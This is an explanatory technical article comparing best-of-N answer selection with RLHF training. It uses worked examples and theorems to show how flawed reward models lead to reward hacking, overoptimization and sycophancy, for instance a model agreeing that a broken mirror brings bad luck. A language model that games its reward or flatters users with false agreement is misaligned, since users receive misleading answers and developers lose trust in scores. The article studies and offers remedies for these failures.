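# Reward models used to select answers at inference and reward models used only in training: how each shapes the response a user receives

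## What a reward model does, and the two points at which it can act

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score for how good the response is. Developers of AI assistants build reward models because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Some papers call a reward model a preference model.

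The score can affect what a user reads at two points. When answering a user, a system can draw several candidate answers from a language model and return the one that scores highest. This is best-of-N selection, where N is the number of candidates, also called reranking or rejection sampling in older papers. Alternatively, developers can use the scores in training to adjust the language model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), then release the model without the scorer. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and a reward model that is not used after training is a training-time-only reward model. Both approaches can use the same reward model. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists reranking finished answers and supplying a reward for RLHF as two uses of one ordinary reward model.

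### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes in detail one way to train a reward model. Hired labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the 33,000 prompts in this dataset yielded far more pairs than prompts. The team then removed a language model's final layer, which produces word probabilities, and trained the rest to output a single number. They used a reward model of 6 billion parameters even for a main model of 175 billion, because it saved computation and training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable.

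The link between a ranking and a number is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt *x* and two responses, it turns the two scores *r* into the probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

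Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. In training, the preferred response is already known. For every pair in the data, the training program computes a loss, −log σ(score of the preferred response − score of the rejected one), and adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the average loss. The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the preferred response leads by two points, and 2.13 if it trails by two points, so the loss is largest when the model scores the rejected response higher by a wide margin.

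The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score would leave each predicted preference unchanged. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, that comparison data therefore cannot determine an absolute level of quality. The InstructGPT team set the zero point by convention, shifting the scale so that the labelers' demonstration answers averaged zero. Best-of-N selection does not need that convention because it only compares answers to the same prompt.

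### Why the score is only a proxy

The reward model estimates which answer a labeler would choose, which can differ from which answer is good. Labelers often disagree. Those who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separately hired group did so 77.3% of the time. The labelers also hadn't written the prompts themselves, so they had to guess what the people who wrote them wanted.

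The instructions given to labelers matter as much as the noise in their comparisons. During training, the InstructGPT labelers put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluation the team told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". Even a reward model that reproduced the training comparisons perfectly would have encoded a different standard from the one used in the final evaluation. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web, reports that its labelers also found subtle fabrications hard to spot. A false sentence that reads well can therefore win a comparison, and the reward model is then trained on that result.

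Researchers therefore distinguish the proxy reward, which is the score a system optimizes, from the gold reward, which is the separate standard an experiment treats as the truth. The gold reward may come from a panel of people or a checkable answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a second, larger reward model in place of people.

### One request, followed through both systems

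Suppose a user writes that she broke a mirror this morning and will now have seven years of bad luck, and asks what the assistant thinks. GPT-3, an earlier language model, made the same prediction under one version of the prompt when the WebGPT team asked it about a smashed mirror.

With N set to 4, the selection system sends the prompt four times to the starting model, meaning the model before any optimization against the reward model. Language models choose each word partly at random, so the four runs give different answers. In this example, one corrects the belief curtly, one corrects it kindly and adds a word about sweeping up the glass, one commiserates and agrees, and one rambles. The reward model scores each answer together with the prompt, giving 1.1, 1.8, 1.5 and −0.4 in that order (the numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical). The system delivers the kind correction and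 deletes the other three answers, so the user never sees them. If the reward model had overrated the agreeing answer by 0.4 points, the user would have received that one instead, even though two of the starting model's four answers corrected the belief.

Selection can only return one of the candidates the model has generated, so if none contains a good correction, even a perfectly accurate scorer cannot deliver one. This limit depends on coverage, which is how likely the starting model is to produce good responses. If each draw has a 5% chance of being good, 16 candidates will include at least one good answer about 56% of the time, and 64 candidates about 96% of the time.

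In the RLHF system, the reward model is used only in training, before the user types anything. The developers had the language model answer thousands of other prompts, scored the answers with the reward model, and adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Perhaps none of those prompts mentioned a mirror, but if warm agreement scored slightly higher than correction across them, the adjusted weights make agreement more likely whenever a user states a belief. The model writes one answer, and the user receives it without any scoring, even if it happens to be worse than the model's usual answers. This also means that a scoring error specific to this answer can't affect the user. The reward model's errors affect the user only if they favored the same kind of answer often enough in training to change the weights noticeably.

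This kind of agreement, at the expense of accuracy, is called sycophancy. Lambert attributes it partly to preference data that gives too much weight to being supportive. It can arise in both systems, but in different ways.

### How RLHF changes the weights

The InstructGPT team began RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, training GPT-3 to imitate example answers that labelers had written for about 13,000 prompts. This produced the starting model. The team then trained the reward model as described above. The last stage used 31,000 prompts from users of OpenAI's API and no human labels, because the reward model now scored the answers.

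This last stage is a loop in which the language model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization, or PPO, changes the language model's weights. A companion network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect. PPO makes the words of a response more probable where the result was better than that estimate and less probable where it was worse. It also limits how far each update can move the model from its previous version, because large jumps make training unstable. PPO is the classical choice, but newer algorithms do the same job. Direct preference optimization, which Liu and colleagues treat as a separate family, trains on the comparisons without building a reward model.

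Small steps can still add up to a long journey, and so RLHF usually includes a second restraint, the KL penalty. The quantity that the InstructGPT team maximized for each response was, leaving aside an optional term that preserved general language skills,

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to the response and π<sub>start</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability under the starting model. If training has made a response ten times as likely as it used to be, the logarithm is 2.3; with β at 0.1 the response loses 0.23 points of reward. The average of this logarithm over the responses that the model in training produces is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure in nats, the units of the natural logarithm, of how far one distribution over responses has moved from another. It is zero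 when the two are identical, and it grows fast when the new model favours responses that the starting model would hardly ever have given. The ideal result of training with this penalty is the tilted distribution, in which each response keeps its starting probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward and then rescaled.

Best-of-N selection also shifts the distribution of answers users receive, even though it doesn't change the model's weights, so one can measure its KL divergence too. Gao and colleagues describe selection as a local search around the starting model, whereas each RLHF step starts from where the previous one ended.

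Optimization pressure is how strongly a system optimizes for the reward model's score. It rises with N in selection, and with more training steps or a weaker KL penalty in RLHF. A scorer is useful only if the system applies some pressure, but beyond a certain amount, the proxy reward may keep rising while the gold reward falls, which is called overoptimization. Gao and colleagues note that this can occur with either method and present it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

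Overoptimization differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model may earn high scores on new prompts too, but those scores no longer match what people wanted. This often happens through reward hacking, which means scoring highly by exploiting the reward model's errors rather than by answering better. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and rare words that a model repeats because some accident of reward-model training gave them a high score.

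### Cost, delay and replacement

Selection requires no training of the main model, but it adds computation to every request. At N = 64, the system generates 64 answers and discards 63. *WebGPT* found that some selection used a given computing budget efficiently but too much did not, so it used 4 candidates with its smallest model, 16 with the middle one and 64 with the largest. Each additional candidate brings a smaller improvement, as *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes, but takes the same amount of computation. RLHF requires a large amount of computation once, for a training run that needs the reward model and the starting model alongside the model in training. After that, the system generates a single answer per request. If computation is the only concern, a developer has reason to use selection for a service with few requests and training for one with very many.

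Because a server can generate candidates in parallel, the wait need not grow as fast as the computation. According to *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025), generating two candidates doubles the computation for generation but adds only modestly to the wait, and most of the added time comes from running the reward model. *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) timed larger batches with an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematical problems. Parallel generation was still slower than producing one answer, and the reward model added further time and memory. Abandoning all but one candidate early cut the wait by nearly half, and by more as the number of candidates grew. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) aims for a similar saving by scoring unfinished answers with the reward model and stopping the weak ones.

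A user may care less about the total time than about the time to the first word. *Eloquent* (2024) describes ordinary chatbots as sending each word or word fragment to the screen as soon as the model produces it. A plain best-of-N system cannot do this because it has not yet selected the answer it will deliver. In the timing scheme of *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (2025), scoring starts only once all candidates are available, so the user waits for the slowest candidate and then for the scorer. A model trained with RLHF can stream its one answer as usual, with no reward model loaded.

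Selection at inference, however, is easier to correct when the reward model turns out to be wrong, or when its owners change their minds about what a good answer is. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the developer can update the reward model and the next request will benefit. The developer can also change N from one request to the next, and setting it to 1 restores the starting model's ordinary behaviour. After RLHF, deleting the faulty reward model has no effect on responses because it has already shaped the language model's weights. The developer has to train the language model again, either from the starting model or from the current one. Replacing the reward model used for selection takes less work than this, but somebody still has to collect new comparisons and train the new reward model on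 them.

A system can use a reward model in both training and answer selection. *WebGPT* tested a system that trained a model by RLHF and then picked the best of several of its answers (best-of-N), using the same reward model for both steps. An error in that reward model can then affect the answer twice, once through the weights and once through the selection. Lambert reports that techniques related to best-of-N are common in the "Pro" tiers of commercial chat products, which use extra computation on a query. The models behind such products have typically already had preference training.

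Selected answers can also become training data. A developer generates perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each of many prompts, keeps those with the highest scores and fine-tunes the model on them. Lambert calls this rejection sampling, but *WebGPT* uses the same name for selection at delivery, so a reader cannot tell from the term alone whether the reward model runs while the user waits. When the goal is to train a model whose single answer resembles the one best-of-N selection would have delivered, the procedure is distillation of best-of-N, and the reward model again does not run when the user asks about the mirror.

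## The mathematics of what each method delivers

Selection and RLHF both reweight the starting model's possible answers, moving probability towards those with higher scores. But they use the scores differently, and a small invented example shows how much that matters.

Suppose the starting model has only three possible answers to a prompt. It gives a plain answer 60% of the time, a helpful one 35% of the time, and a flattering but false one 5% of the time. The reward model scores these answers 0, 1 and 2, but their true quality is 0.5, 1 and 0, so it wrongly ranks the flattering answer first. A single answer from the starting model has an average quality of 0.65.

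### The distribution that selection delivers

With N set to 4, the system delivers the plain answer only if all four candidates are plain, which happens 0.6⁴ = 13.0% of the time. It delivers the flattering answer if at least one candidate is flattering, which happens 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5% of the time. It delivers the helpful answer the remaining 68.5% of the time. Average quality rises to 0.75.

By the same calculation, at N = 16 the user receives a flattering answer 56% of the time, and average quality falls to 0.44. Four candidates usually include a helpful answer and usually don't include a flattering one. Sixteen almost always include a helpful answer, but more than half the time they also include a flattering one, which the reward model then picks.

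Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved the general version for any finite set of answers with distinct scores:

$$\pi_N(y \mid x) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

Here *F*(*y*) is the probability that a fresh answer from the starting model scores no higher than *y*, and *F*⁻(*y*) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. For the helpful answer, *F*(*y*) = 0.95 and *F*⁻(*y*) = 0.6.

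A real language model has an enormous number of possible answers, nearly all of them very improbable. For that case Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, treat the scores as continuous, with no two answers tied, and the formula becomes

$$\pi_N(y \mid x) = N \, U(y)^{N-1} \, \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)$$

where *U*(*y*) is the answer's quantile, the fraction of the starting model's answers that score no higher than it does. With N = 4, an answer of median score becomes half as likely as before (4 × 0.5³). An answer at the 90th percentile becomes 2.9 times as likely, and the very best answer 4 times as likely. No answer can become more than N times as likely, however high its score.

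### The distribution that training aims for

For a distribution π over responses, the RLHF objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. A few lines of algebra show that the tilted distribution maximizes it. Written out, with *Z* as the total that makes the probabilities sum to one, that distribution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

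Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *r* = β log(π\*/π<sub>start</sub>) + β log *Z*. Put this expression for the reward into the objective, and the terms in π<sub>start</sub> cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique best choice. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) work through a similar derivation step by step in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*.

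In the example, with β at 1, the tilt multiplies the three starting probabilities by *e*⁰, *e*¹ and *e*², giving 0.60, 0.95 and 0.37. Dividing each by their total, 1.92, gives probabilities of 31% for the plain answer, 50% for the helpful one and 19% for the flattering one. Average quality is 0.65, the same as before training, because the extra flattery cancels the benefit of the extra helpful answers.

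All this assumes that the optimizer can set the probability of every answer to every prompt independently. A real training run adjusts one set of weights for all prompts, learns from a finite number of samples, and stops at some point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, note that PPO only approximates the tilted distribution, and does so when it runs close to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model. The formula for selection, by contrast, describes exactly what the sampling procedure does. By the last equation, an imperfect run's objective falls short of the maximum by β times the KL divergence between the trained model and the tilted distribution, but the equation does not show which answers the trained model will produce too often.

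### Ranks against magnitudes

If the flattering answer's score rises from 2 to 5 and nothing else changes, selection delivers exactly what it did before, because the order of the three answers is the same. In the tilted distribution, however, the flattering answer's multiplier rises from *e*² ≈ 7.4 to *e*⁵ ≈ 148, its share rises from 19% to 83%, and average quality drops to 0.14.

| Distribution | Plain | Helpful | Flattering | Average quality |
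|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0.65 |
| Selection, N = 4 | 13.0% | 68.5% | 18.5% | 0.75 |
| Selection, N = 16 | under 0.1% | 44.0% | 56.0% | 0.44 |
| Tilt (β = 1), flattering answer scores 1.1 | 35.3% | 55.9% | 8.8% | 0.74 |
| Tilt (β = 1), flattering answer scores 2 | 31.2% | 49.5% | 19.2% | 0.65 |
| Tilt (β = 1), flattering answer scores 5 | 6.7% | 10.6% | 82.7% | 0.14 |

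The tilt's sensitivity to the size of the reward gap can also help. If the flattering answer scores only slightly higher than the helpful one, 1.1 against 1, the tilt produces the flattering answer only 8.8% of the time. Selection with N = 4 still delivers it 18.5% of the time, because selection picks the highest-scoring answer whether it leads by 0.1 or by 4.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, raising the flattering answer's score from 2 to 5 raises the share of comparisons it should win against the plain answer from 88% to 99.3%. Training on score magnitudes therefore uses information about how strong a preference is, provided the reward model has estimated that strength well. Ordinary selection ignores that information, so a wildly inflated score has no effect unless it changes the order of the answers.

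Selection multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to *U*<sup>N−1</sup>, and training by a factor proportional to *e*<sup>r/β</sup>. The two methods give answers the same probabilities only if the score equals a constant plus β(N − 1) log *U*. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) proved in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that this condition is necessary and sufficient when scores are continuous and distinct. It requires that scores have a maximum and that each halving of the quantile *U* lower the score by the same number of points. Training on comparisons doesn't force a reward model's scores into this shape. If a few answers score far above the rest, training favours them more than selection does, and if the best scores are close together, it favours them less.

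The contrast is between using the size of scores and using their rank, and a developer can do either at inference or in training. Jiao and colleagues analyse soft best-of-N, which draws N candidates and picks one at random with probability proportional to *e*<sup>r/β</sup>. For bounded scores, its output converges to the tilted distribution as N grows. As β approaches zero for a fixed set of candidates, it becomes ordinary best-of-N. A soft selector with β at 1 and a very large N would therefore deliver the flattering answer 83% of the time once its score reached 5. Conversely, a developer could make training depend on ranks by replacing every score with its quantile before RLHF.

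### How far selection moves the distribution

Researchers often compare the two methods at equal KL divergence from the starting model, on the reasoning that a small divergence preserves the model's other abilities. For selection with continuous scores, the divergence follows from the quantile formula. An answer's probability changes by a factor of N *U*<sup>N−1</sup>, so the average logarithm of that factor over delivered answers is log N + (N − 1) times the average of log *U*. The delivered answer has the highest of N random quantiles, for which log *U* averages −1/N. Hence

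$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}) = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This gives 0.64 nats at N = 4, 1.84 at N = 16 and 3.17 at N = 64. Doubling N adds at most about 0.7 nats, so moving far from the model's original distribution by selection takes exponentially many candidates.

Many papers treated this formula as exact for language models. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 has the higher reward. At most, selection can make the output 1 every time, which is log 2 = 0.69 nats away from the starting model. But the formula keeps growing with N and exceeds 1.8 nats at N = 16.

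The error comes from repeated answers. The continuous derivation treats every draw as a new answer with its own rank, but in the coin-flip model most draws repeat an answer already in the pool, and choosing between identical answers changes nothing. In the three-answer example, the true divergence is 0.50 at N = 4, where the formula gives 0.64, and 1.45 at N = 16, where the formula gives 1.84. The true divergence can never exceed log 20 = 3.0, which it would reach if the system delivered only the flattering answer.

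How much this matters depends on the prompt. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, which is negligible for a long essay because the model would hardly ever write it the same way twice. If the top-scoring answer has a substantial probability, the overstatement grows without limit as N increases. For the question "What is the capital of France?", the team found the formula clearly too high with Gemma 9B, a Google language model, even at N of about 20. They also proposed an estimate that uses the starting model's probability of the delivered answer. This estimate was close to the true divergence in their numerical tests, but they could only conjecture that on average it is never below the true value.

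Papers that used the formula to plot selection, including the scaling study by Gao and colleagues, therefore showed a divergence from the starting model equal to or greater than the true value. Correcting it would make selection's trade-off between reward and divergence look the same or better.

### How close selection comes to the best possible trade-off

One measure of the benefit of selection is its win rate, the chance that a delivered answer outscores a fresh answer from the starting model, with a tie counting as half a win. If the selector chooses from N answers, the fresh answer brings the total to N + 1. Without ties, each is equally likely to score highest, so the selected answer wins with probability N/(N + 1), which is 80% at N = 4 and 94% at N = 16. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is an upper bound, because identical answers produce ties, which lower the win rate.

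Gui and colleagues worked out the highest win rate possible at a given KL divergence. Since a win depends only on which answer scores higher, the problem is the RLHF objective with each score replaced by its quantile, *U*. The solution tilts the starting distribution by that quantile, making each answer's probability proportional to π<sub>start</sub> *e*<sup>cU</sup>, where the constant *c* sets the divergence. Best-of-N comes very close to the maximum win rate. At the divergence of best-of-4, their formulas give a maximum of 80.4%, against 80% for best-of-4 itself. The gap is widest at N = 2, but even there it is less than one percentage point. The proof assumes continuous scores without ties, an assumption they consider mild because a language model has so many possible responses.

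This result depends heavily on the choice of win rate as the measure. Gui and colleagues justify it by arguing that preference judgements establish only the order of the scores, so their average has no firm meaning. They accept that win rate is the wrong measure where scores have an absolute scale and a narrow win should count for less than a large one. They also point out that models at the same KL divergence can behave very differently, so a high win rate for a given divergence doesn't guarantee that the answers keep the qualities a developer wanted to preserve.

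It matters more to the user that the win rate is calculated from the same scores that selection maximizes. In the three-answer example, selection with N = 16 has a win rate of 89% by the reward model's scores, while true quality has fallen from 0.65 to 0.44. A system can be close to optimal for a mistaken reward model, and any guarantee about true quality then depends on assumptions about the mistakes.

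The ordinary tilted distribution has, by definition, the highest average score for a given divergence. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that any method that comes within ε of its average score, without exceeding its divergence, must lie within a KL divergence of ε/β from it. This guarantee is loose when the penalty is weak, because β is then small. They also showed that best-of-N approaches the tilted distribution as answers get longer, under the strong assumptions that the model draws each token (a word or word fragment) independently of the ones before it and that the reward is a sum of separate scores for each token. In their example, with a vocabulary of three symbols and answers ten symbols long, selecting from about three candidates gave almost the same average mix of symbols as the tilted distribution.

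Balasundaram and Rameshwar relaxed the first assumption by letting each token depend on a fixed number of preceding tokens, and they used a reward that is a sum of local terms. This dependence is closer to how a language model writes, but a reward that depends on whether an essay's conclusion contradicts its introduction is not such a sum. They proved that the divergence per token between the two methods vanishes, but a tiny difference per token can still add up over a long answer.

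Selection can also require too many candidates. These results set N, the number of candidates, to the exponential of the total divergence, which grows with the length of the answer. For a 500-token answer, a divergence of 0.01 nats per token totals 5 nats and requires about 150 candidates. A divergence of 0.1 nats per token totals 50 nats and requires about 5 × 10²¹ candidates, more than any computer could generate. The asymptotic results therefore explain why selection can compete with training at modest divergences, but they give no practical way to reproduce a heavily trained model by sampling.

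Two methods can have nearly the same trade-off curve and still give users different answers. Beirami and colleagues worked through a model with three possible answers, whose probabilities were 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. Best-of-N and the optimal tilt gave nearly identical curves of win rate against divergence, but the distributions behind such curves could differ considerably.

In the flattery example, setting β to about 0.69 gives the tilted distribution a divergence of 0.50 nats, the same as selection with N = 4. At that divergence, the tilt necessarily has the higher average score, 1.11 against 1.06. But it produces the flattering answer 30% of the time, and its true quality is 0.60, against 0.75 for selection. Its answers are worse because the extra score comes from the flattering answer, which the reward model scores too high. If the flattering answer's score were 1.1, the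 tilt would compare much better.

### When a behaviour becomes more common

Real answers do not come in three types, so it helps to have a test that works for any behaviour. Let *g*(*x*, *y*) measure some property of an answer. It could be 1 if the answer agrees with a false belief and 0 otherwise, or it could be the answer's length, up to some limit. Shapira and colleagues proved an exact formula for how each method changes the average of *g*. For the tilted distribution (their Theorem 1, rewritten with β as the weight of the KL penalty),

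$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\, \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{start}}\!\left(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\right)$$

and for best-of-N selection (their Theorem 3),

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[g] = N\, \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{start}}\!\left(g,\; U^{N-1}\right)$$

Cov is the covariance over the starting model's answers, and it is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour has a positive covariance with the exponential of the score, and selection does so exactly when the behaviour has a positive covariance with a power of the score's quantile.

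For the flattering answer, the first formula gives a rise of (0.369 − 0.05 × 1.92) / 1.92 = 14.2 percentage points, from a 5% share to 19.2%, as before. The second formula requires that the top candidate is never tied, but in the three-answer example two candidates can easily be identical. The formula applies if each type of answer instead stands for many wordings with slightly different scores. The flattering wordings then fill the top 5% of quantiles, and at N = 4 their share rises by 13.5 points, to 18.5%.

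Light training increases agreement with a user's false belief when answers that agree with it score higher on average than answers that correct it. Stronger optimization pressure can reverse this effect, because exponentials and high powers of the quantile give increasing weight to the highest scores.

Suppose half the starting model's answers agree with a false belief and half correct it. Every correction scores 1. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers score 0 and one in ten scores 4, so agreeing answers average only 0.4. A weak tilt with β = 10 lowers their share from 50% to 49%, but a stronger tilt with β = 1 raises it to 70%. Selecting the highest-scoring of N answers lowers the share to 30% at N = 2 but raises it to 56% at N = 16. A developer who tested this reward model only at N = 2 would conclude that it discourages sycophancy, although it encourages sycophancy at N = 16.

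For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the formula for training contains the factor *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the behaviour's starting frequency. Shapira and colleagues conclude that if the starting model almost never agrees with a particular falsehood, optimization has almost nothing to amplify. This follows directly for selection, which can multiply an answer's probability by at most N. The conclusion holds for training only while the scores are moderate, because a large enough lead in score can outweigh a small starting probability.

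### Reach: which answers each method can find

Suppose that one answer in 10,000 from the starting model contains an exploit that the reward model scores very highly. With N = 16, about 0.16% of candidate pools contain the exploit, so users receive it in at most that share of requests, even if it always gets the highest score. That is about sixteen times as often as without selection, but the rate does not grow from one request to the next.

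At the exploit's starting frequency, a training run that samples a million answers would produce it about 100 times. Each time PPO reinforced the exploit, it would become more common in later batches, giving PPO more chances to reinforce it again. This growth may not happen in a given run, because the KL penalty counteracts it and updates driven by other answers may happen to suppress the exploit.

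That protection can be weak. Under the tilted distribution with β = 0.1, an exploit that starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and scores only 0.92 points above all other answers would make up about half of the ideal trained model's output.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), a framework paper without new language-model experiments, compares the two methods. Wahi explains that a language model ordinarily gives every possible sequence of words some positive probability, however small, so training usually does not create answers that the starting model could never give. Training can, however, take an answer too rare to appear in a realistic number of samples and make it common, and it can extend the behaviour to many prompts.

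The same ability to make rare answers common can be an advantage, because training may find an excellent problem-solving method that appears in only one of 10,000 answers and make it routine.

Wahi also warns against ranking the methods only by their distance from the starting model, because a small shift can be enough to make an already common error much more likely. The flattering answer is one such error. The starting model produces it 5% of the time, so it often appears among sixteen candidates, and selection delivers it in more than half of requests.

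## When a flawed reward model makes answers worse: theory and remedies

In the three-answer example, average quality rose from 0.65 to 0.75 at N = 4 and fell to 0.44 at N = 16. The average score rose throughout, so a developer who watched only the scores would have seen steady improvement. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) define this pattern for any method with a setting, such as N, that raises both the average proxy reward and the KL divergence from the starting model. Inference-time reward hacking occurs if, beyond some value of that setting, average true quality falls while the other two quantities keep rising. They call that value the hacking threshold. In the example it is N = 4, where average quality is 0.750, compared with 0.749 at N = 3 and 0.735 at N = 5.

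One explanation for the fall in answer quality compares selection to an auction. If several bidders estimate what an item is worth, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it, which economists call the winner's curse. Similarly, when a reward model scores N answers, the highest score is more likely than the others to include a large error in the answer's favour. A reward model whose errors average zero over the starting model's answers can therefore still overrate the answers that users receive.

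### The shapes that true quality can take

Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways average true quality can change as optimization pressure increases. It can rise steadily, rise and then fall (reward hacking), fall and then rise (which they call reward grokking), or fall from the start. They relate each pattern to whether true quality rises or falls with the score at the bottom and top of the score range. Reward hacking corresponds to a score that separates bad answers from decent ones but misranks the best.

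Their theorem states that no other shape is possible for any bounded measure of true quality, but this claim is too strong. Suppose that answers are good if their scores lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 1%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-N then returns a good answer 41% of the time at N = 1, 63% at N = 3, 29% at N = 25 and 87% at N = 200, so the curve turns twice. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with N. The four shapes are the only possible ones if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. A developer who can't assume this should measure quality over the whole range of N being considered, because the first peak may not be the highest.

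### Choosing N, or choosing less strictly

To find the threshold, Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm called HedgeTune. The developer collects answers from the starting model and gives each one two scores, the proxy reward and a gold reward. The algorithm replaces each proxy reward with its quantile *u*, so that the formula from the previous section gives the distribution that selection would deliver at any N. It then looks for the N at which a small increase would no longer change the average gold reward *g*:

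$$\int_0^1 g(u)\,(1 + N \log u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0$$

HedgeTune doesn't need access to the language model's weights or probabilities, but it needs the gold reward, which is hard to obtain. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting it from a stronger language model acting as judge, or from a better reward model that costs too much to run on every request. The developer needs this signal only once, for calibration. The chosen N is only as good as this signal, and it may not suit prompts unlike those in the calibration set.

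The same procedure can tune soft best-of-N, which delivers one of the N scored candidates at random, with probability proportional to *e*<sup>r/β</sup>. A small β keeps the choice close to ordinary best-of-N, and a very large β makes all candidates almost equally likely. For the four answers to the broken-mirror message, which scored 1.1, 1.8, 1.5 and −0.4, soft selection with β = 1 delivers the kind correction 43% of the time and the agreeing answer 32% of the time. If the reward model overrates the agreeing answer by 0.4 points, ordinary best-of-N always delivers it, while soft selection delivers it only 41% of the time. But when the scores are right, soft selection often delivers an answer that the reward model correctly ranked lower.

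Khalaf and colleagues also introduce best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates for each request (one plus a Poisson-distributed number) and then selects the one with the highest score. When scores are uniformly distributed, the resulting distribution is almost identical to the tilted distribution, with a gap in KL divergence of at most 0.007 nats at equal average reward. They describe the method as a way to approximate RLHF without fine-tuning a new model for every penalty strength. However, it uses only the order of the scores, so it imitates training on quantiles and doesn't reproduce what RLHF would do with the raw scores if one answer scored far above the rest.

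In a controlled test, the team generated 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt with Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model. They made the proxy reward equal to the gold reward except at the top of the range, where higher proxy rewards meant lower gold rewards. When this disagreement was confined to the top 5% of responses, optimally tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-N from roughly N = 50 upwards. A more realistic test used proxy reward models of 44 million parameters, trained on comparisons labelled by a larger reward model. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were wrong. Tuning N or β recovered the peak gold reward when reward hacking occurred, but when the proxy conflicted with the gold reward throughout, it was best to ignore the proxy.

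### Coverage and the scorer's error

A developer can do better than react to a measured peak if theory predicts how much a scorer's errors will cost. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive such a prediction from two quantities. One is the reward model's mean squared error ε² over the starting model's ordinary answers. The other, *C*, measures coverage, by comparing the starting model with some better target model π<sub>target</sub> that the developer would like to match:

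$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{target}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

If the target always gives an answer that the starting model gives 35% of the time, *C* is 1/0.35, or about 2.9. If the starting model gives it once in 1,000 answers, *C* is 1,000, so a high *C* means poor coverage.

Regret is the difference in average true quality between the target and the answers a method delivers. Huang and colleagues proved that whatever method a developer uses to select answers, there are cases in which the regret is at least a quarter of √(*C*ε²), however much computation the method uses. For ordinary best-of-N with enough candidates, they proved an upper limit, which up to a constant factor is

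$$\text{regret} \;\lesssim\; \frac{R\,C \log(R/\varepsilon^2)}{N} + \sqrt{N \varepsilon^2}$$

where *R* is the highest possible reward. The first term falls as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer as good as the target's. The second term rises with N because selection can make an answer up to N times as likely as before, which can multiply the average squared error by as much as N.

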